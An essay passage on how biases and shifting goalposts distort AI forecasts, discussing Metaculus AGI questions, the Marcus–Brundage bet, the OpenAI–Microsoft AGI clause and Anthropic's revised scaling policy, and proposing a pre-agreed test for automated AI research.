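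Training can reduce the blind spot. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, people who played the game were less inclined to think themselves unusually unbiased, and the effect lasted two months. But this may not improve their other judgements. Among the risk analysts and students, those whose blind spot shrank most were not the ones whose confirmation bias fell most. The trials also didn't record how people used their training in an argument. A researcher could test this by giving trained and untrained people two equally flawed essays, one for and one against strict AI regulation, and counting the flaws they noticed in each.

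### Correcting one bias at a time

When several biases affect an estimate, removing one can make the estimate worse. Morewedge and colleagues mention evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking. Correcting that mistake could lead some of them to smoke more.

Suppose that the true risk of some AI disaster is 10%. Someone's estimate is 6 points lower because no such disaster has happened before and 4 points higher because of films, so they say 8%. If a course teaches them to ignore films but not to allow for the missing precedent, they will say 4%. Removing one of their two biases has tripled their error, from 2 points to 6.

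The same can happen in a group. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and half of a committee estimates it at 19% and the other half at 1%, so their average is right. If training persuades only the worried half to correct their estimates to 10%, those members become more accurate, but the committee's average falls to 5.5%. A committee that decides by its average would have done better without the training.

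Methods that don't assume the direction of an error are less likely to overcorrect, which is a good reason to consider the opposite in both directions, asking why an estimate might be too high and why it might be too low. Adjusting an estimate afterwards requires knowing the direction and size of the error. Heerma van Voss and colleagues point out that confirmation bias can make analysts overestimate or underestimate a risk, depending on what they believed at the start. An official who receives only the finished forecast can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

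## Criteria fixed in advance: benchmarks, bets and safety thresholds

People can guard against moving goalposts by writing down, before the result is in, what would count as success, who will decide and what will happen as a result. This works even if nobody knows which way anyone is biased. If the machine passes, a critic can still ask for a harder test, but can't credibly claim that it failed the original one.

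### Records against hindsight

Hindsight bias makes memory a poor substitute for a written record. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students were later asked to recall their estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

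The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner where someone asked how long AI would take to prove the hypothesis and suggested several more years. News of the proof came the next morning. Guests who hadn't written down a forecast could easily come to believe they had half expected it.

A written probability records what someone predicted, but the outcome can still seem obvious in retrospect. Recording the reasoning as well helps reduce this hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1987, the psychologist Martin Davies had people note their thoughts about possible outcomes before learning which one had occurred. They showed less hindsight bias when they could look at those notes again afterwards. The experiments were not about AI, but the method is easy to copy. If a sceptic writes "not before 2035, because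 it needs a new kind of mathematics", people can later check both the date and the claim about mathematics.

### Metaculus's AGI questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put one of the best-known AI questions to users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for convincing chatbots
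- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

These conditions are much more exact than "human-level AI", but some are outdated. In 2020, the limit on SAT exams in the training data was a sensible precaution against memorised answers. Companies now train models on much of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a model that can prove new theorems could fail to meet the criteria because of this limit.

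The Loebner Prize poses a different problem because its organisers last held the contest in 2019. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous". The words "of the type" allow a similar test to count for the AGI question, but people disagree about how hard such a test would be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with opponents trying to make the machine fail. According to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought in February 2026 that models had met every condition except the Atari game.

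Jones and Bergen's result with GPT-4.5 doesn't settle this, because it came from short, casual chats. A determined judge could also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids, and the system would then fail because of company policy rather than a lack of ability.

Under the rules in Metaculus (2023), the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by majority vote. The author chooses both experts "in good faith", so anyone who distrusts the author has little reason to accept the panel's decision, though a panel is still better than having no judge.

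The median date on Metaculus moved from 2026 in early 2025 to October 2027 by late October that year, even though AI had improved in the meantime. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI progress, or they may have read the conditions more carefully. Because those conditions include an Atari game and a defunct prize, the date is hard to interpret as a forecast of anything that matters for AI risk.

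A second Metaculus question covers a stronger form of AGI, and its median forecast in the same month was June 2033. According to Longterm Wiki, its conditions include general robotic abilities and passing a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, that Metaculus administrators consider well designed. A system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would therefore not count, however large its effects on the world.

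### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it doesn't. On money alone, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91% confident:

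$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage both later promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the bet now decides who picks the charity. An early forecast from 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

A panel that both sides accept will decide. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources (as a guide, $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort), even if nobody has tried. Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

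The table gives the likely status of each task in late 2026, more than a year before the judges have to rule.

| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Plausible, but not formally tested |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably met |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries without invented facts | Plausible, but reliability is in doubt |
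| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausible, but reliability is in doubt |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
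| Turn published proofs into code a computer can check | Probably met, but not formally tested |

A year earlier, the list looked much harder. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus thought no system had done more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and perhaps none had done any. *2025 in AI predictions* says no system had done four, though one might have done the reading task.

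The evidence on games is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Fable beat *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which Ajeya Cotra scored some earlier forecasts. But in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game too recent for models to have memorised much about it, AI agents lost all 21 attempts at one of the lower difficulty settings, even with software built for that game. OpenAI's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of quick learning, though the benchmark's games are simpler than commercial ones.

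The error-free Riemann proof is weaker evidence about coding ability than it seems, because a mathematician guided the work and someone who asks for a payroll program has no proof checker to catch every mistake. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's complex coding tasks involving inference.

The discovery task is the most contentious. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but argues that Alpöge's months of guidance were essential. The bet has included the words "little or no human involvement" since 2024, so this objection isn't a new excuse. It is weaker for other results. De Toffoli and Duede mention that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in October 2026, and according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), its model mostly received a single prompt per problem.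 The judges would have to decide whether any of those solutions was "paradigm-shifting", and how to apply a Nobel standard to a subject that has no Nobel Prize.

If AI fails at both books and screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight remaining tasks for Brundage to win. Even with an independent 90% chance on each task, it would have only a 43% chance of succeeding at all eight. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem early on. In a passage copied in Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage*, he complained that Marcus could claim victory after AI had made a Nobel-quality discovery, just because it hadn't quite written a Pulitzer-quality book. The bet tests whether AI can do eight of the ten tasks, which is a poor measure of whether AI is "mostly hype".

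Marcus and Brundage have handled changes to the terms of their bet well. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they replaced "arbitrary proofs" with 20 papers from different areas, limited to mathematics that existing libraries cover or nearly cover. They also specified the length and quality of the obituaries. They published both changes before the result was known.

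### AGI in the OpenAI and Microsoft agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars depending on a definition of AGI, which gave them more reason to bend its terms than people have in a bet for charity. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the definition from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition leaves open which work counts, how much better the systems must be, and who decides.

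A later agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, instead defined AGI as OpenAI systems capable of earning its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. Accountants could apply this test far more easily than the charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than capability. A cheap assistant with a billion customers might earn that much without outperforming anyone, while a far more capable system might earn less if competitors had similar ones.

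OpenAI and Microsoft also had a stake in when AGI was declared. As The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (2025) points out, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI as soon as possible to regain control of its technology, and Microsoft had a reason to slow that down. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless they had already expired in 2030. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say who would be on the panel or what test it would apply.

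The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. In April they amended the deal, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, subject to a cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI didn't mention the panel, and both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI condition was gone.

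The companies had replaced a disputed concept with dates and amounts, which made business sense. But the panel apparently never ruled on anything, so there is no evidence on whether independent judges can settle such a question when so much money depends on it.

### How safety thresholds work

AI companies also set criteria for danger in advance. A typical safety framework lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company must have in place before a model reaches each one. For example, if a model could substantially help people with only basic training make a biological weapon, the company might have to block dangerous answers and protect the model from theft. The company tests each new model to see which safeguards it needs.

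Safety thresholds reverse the usual incentive to move goalposts. A critic who has underestimated AI may want to raise the standard for calling it intelligent, whereas a company that wants to release a model has a reason to raise the threshold at which it counts as dangerous.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York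 and the European Union.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, without the earlier commitment to pause on its own, and gave several reasons for the change.

Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its pledge was competition. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that effective regulation was lacking, and said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for.

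Another reason was that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected, as *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports. The old policy treated danger as a yes-or-no question, which a model's test results often don't settle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

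Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix on competitors. *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its own leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

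Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics see little reason to expect other companies to keep such a promise if Anthropic, which had made safety central to its reputation, can't.

### A reasoned revision or a moved goalpost

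Strictly speaking, Anthropic didn't move the goalposts, because nobody has shown that a model had become too capable for its safeguards by February 2026. The company dropped the pause requirement before anyone had to apply it. It may have honestly changed its mind, or it may have seen a pause coming and wanted to avoid it.

Ambiguous thresholds are a weak reason for the change. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it can write clearer thresholds or apply the stricter safeguards without giving up the pause.

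The argument from competition is stronger, but it depends on how rivals would react. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if every company continues. If Anthropic pauses, that removes 1 percentage point of risk from its own work, but Anthropic loses influence and less careful companies take the lead. If that adds 2 points, the pause raises the total to 11%. If it adds only half a point, the pause lowers the total to 9.5%. Nobody has measured which of these two estimates is closer to the truth.

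The argument was also only partly new. The 2023 policy allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Version 2.0, from October 2024, went further and allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic openly acknowledged the overall risk. Anthropic had therefore warned that a particular reckless rival could change its plans, but not that competition in general would be enough to end the commitment.

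A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and for an AI company the strongest is the risk of falling behind its rivals. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so its decision looks like both a reasoned change of policy and a broken commitment. Even if pausing alone would do more harm than good, a company can still have been wrong to let people rely on its promise.

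Dated internal documents would help to settle why the company dropped the commitment. If staff expected in early 2026 that an upcoming model would trigger a pause, the critics' case would be much stronger. If they expected to meet every requirement, the commitment was unlikely to restrict the company in the short run, so it had less reason to invent an excuse for dropping it. Later behaviour is also evidence. If the company dropped the commitment because of its rivals, it should be willing to accept a binding one that a law or treaty applies to everyone.

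### How fixed criteria fail

A machine can meet a criterion without having the ability the criterion was meant to test. In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt conceded in August 2026, before AI had reached that level, because it seemed certain to do so soon. Litt had assumed, according to an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, that a model able to write one such paper could write any of them. But AI was doing a fairly small part of what mathematicians do, and using superhuman skills to make up for the ones it lacked.

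Litt lost the bet on the pace of progress and also learned that the test meant less than expected. Both facts matter, and the bet made them easy to separate. Without it, Litt could have mentioned the test's limits and left out the wrong forecast.

Criteria can also be too vague to score a prediction against. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. The investor Nathan Benaich, who publishes the report, scores each year's predictions, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But nobody can fairly score a prediction whose key term is undefined. For the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, AGI meant AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs, and the panel's median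 date was 2050. The 23 years between the two forecasts may largely reflect different definitions of AGI.

Even a carefully worded forecast can be hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra, who had been thinking mostly about the mathematics, called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Anyone scoring the forecast must choose between its literal wording and what it was meant to test, and a biased judge will choose the one that supports their existing view.

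Cotra also noticed that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI. The International Mathematical Olympiad has an official marking scheme, and several AI systems scored full marks on it in July. No AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, a task that is hard to reduce to an exact test. People who accept only precise criteria may end up with a list that exaggerates AI's general ability.

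Another common fault is to name a test without saying what passing it would imply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that people had named no other result so often in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expects the method behind the proof to carry over to anything that people can test, including AI research. Marcus, who like Zador compares the proof to Deep Blue, doubts that the method is so general. If both had written down beforehand what the proof would imply, readers could now check whether either had changed his mind.

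The people a criterion binds may be able to change it. OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their contract whenever both agreed, and Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone. Self-judging doesn't always fail. Litt, who stood to lose $750 on a bet, was also its judge and conceded more than three years early. But a company selling a leading AI model faces a much greater temptation than someone who stands to lose $750 and suffer some embarrassment.

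### A worked template

Suppose a company and its critics want to settle whether AI can do AI research without people, which could make progress much faster and harder to control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this in 2027. Their milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone is clear but makes a poor test, because no company is likely to face that choice.

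Measuring the pace of research has problems too. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If "twice as fast" were the threshold, both sides could claim to be right. A direct comparison with the company's own researchers would be easier to judge:

| Part | What both sides agree in writing |
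|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2027, an AI system can do AI research about as well as the company's own teams, without human help. |
| Test | The judge draws 50 questions at random from projects the company has finished but not published. The system gets the same computing budget as the original team. For each question, three outside researchers read both reports in a common format, without knowing who wrote which, and vote for the better one. |
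| Threshold | The system wins at least 20 of the 50 comparisons. |
| Date | The judge tests each new leading model before the company uses it for research, and runs the last test by the deadline. |
| Judge | An outside evaluator whom the company and a government agency choose together, and whom neither can dismiss alone. |
| Permitted revisions | The judge may replace a leaked or faulty question from a sealed reserve before anyone votes. Any other change applies only to later models, and the judge publishes scores under both versions. |
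| Consequence | If a model reaches the threshold, the company keeps it out of AI research until outside reviewers approve the safeguards. If none does by the deadline, the claim counts as false. |
| If rivals continue | After 90 days the company may resume without approval, but only if a rival has passed the same test and carried on. It must then publish its own estimate of the risk. |

The threshold is 20 rather than 25 because missing a dangerous system is worse than a false alarm. A system exactly as good as the human teams would win about half of the comparisons on average. It would reach a threshold of 20 about 94% of the time, but would miss a threshold of 25 by chance 44% of the time. A much weaker system that wins a quarter of comparisons on average would reach 20 about 1% of the time.

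The last row deals with the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. Some critics will find 90 days far too short, but they can argue about it now, before either side knows which companies will be ahead.

Passing the test would show that a system can do research, not that it would do harm. Both sides should therefore also write down how each result would change their estimate of the risk. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% might write that a pass would raise the estimate to 6% and a fail would lower it to 1%. A sceptic who thinks a pass would change nothing can write that down too, and the critics can ask before the test what result would change the sceptic's estimate.
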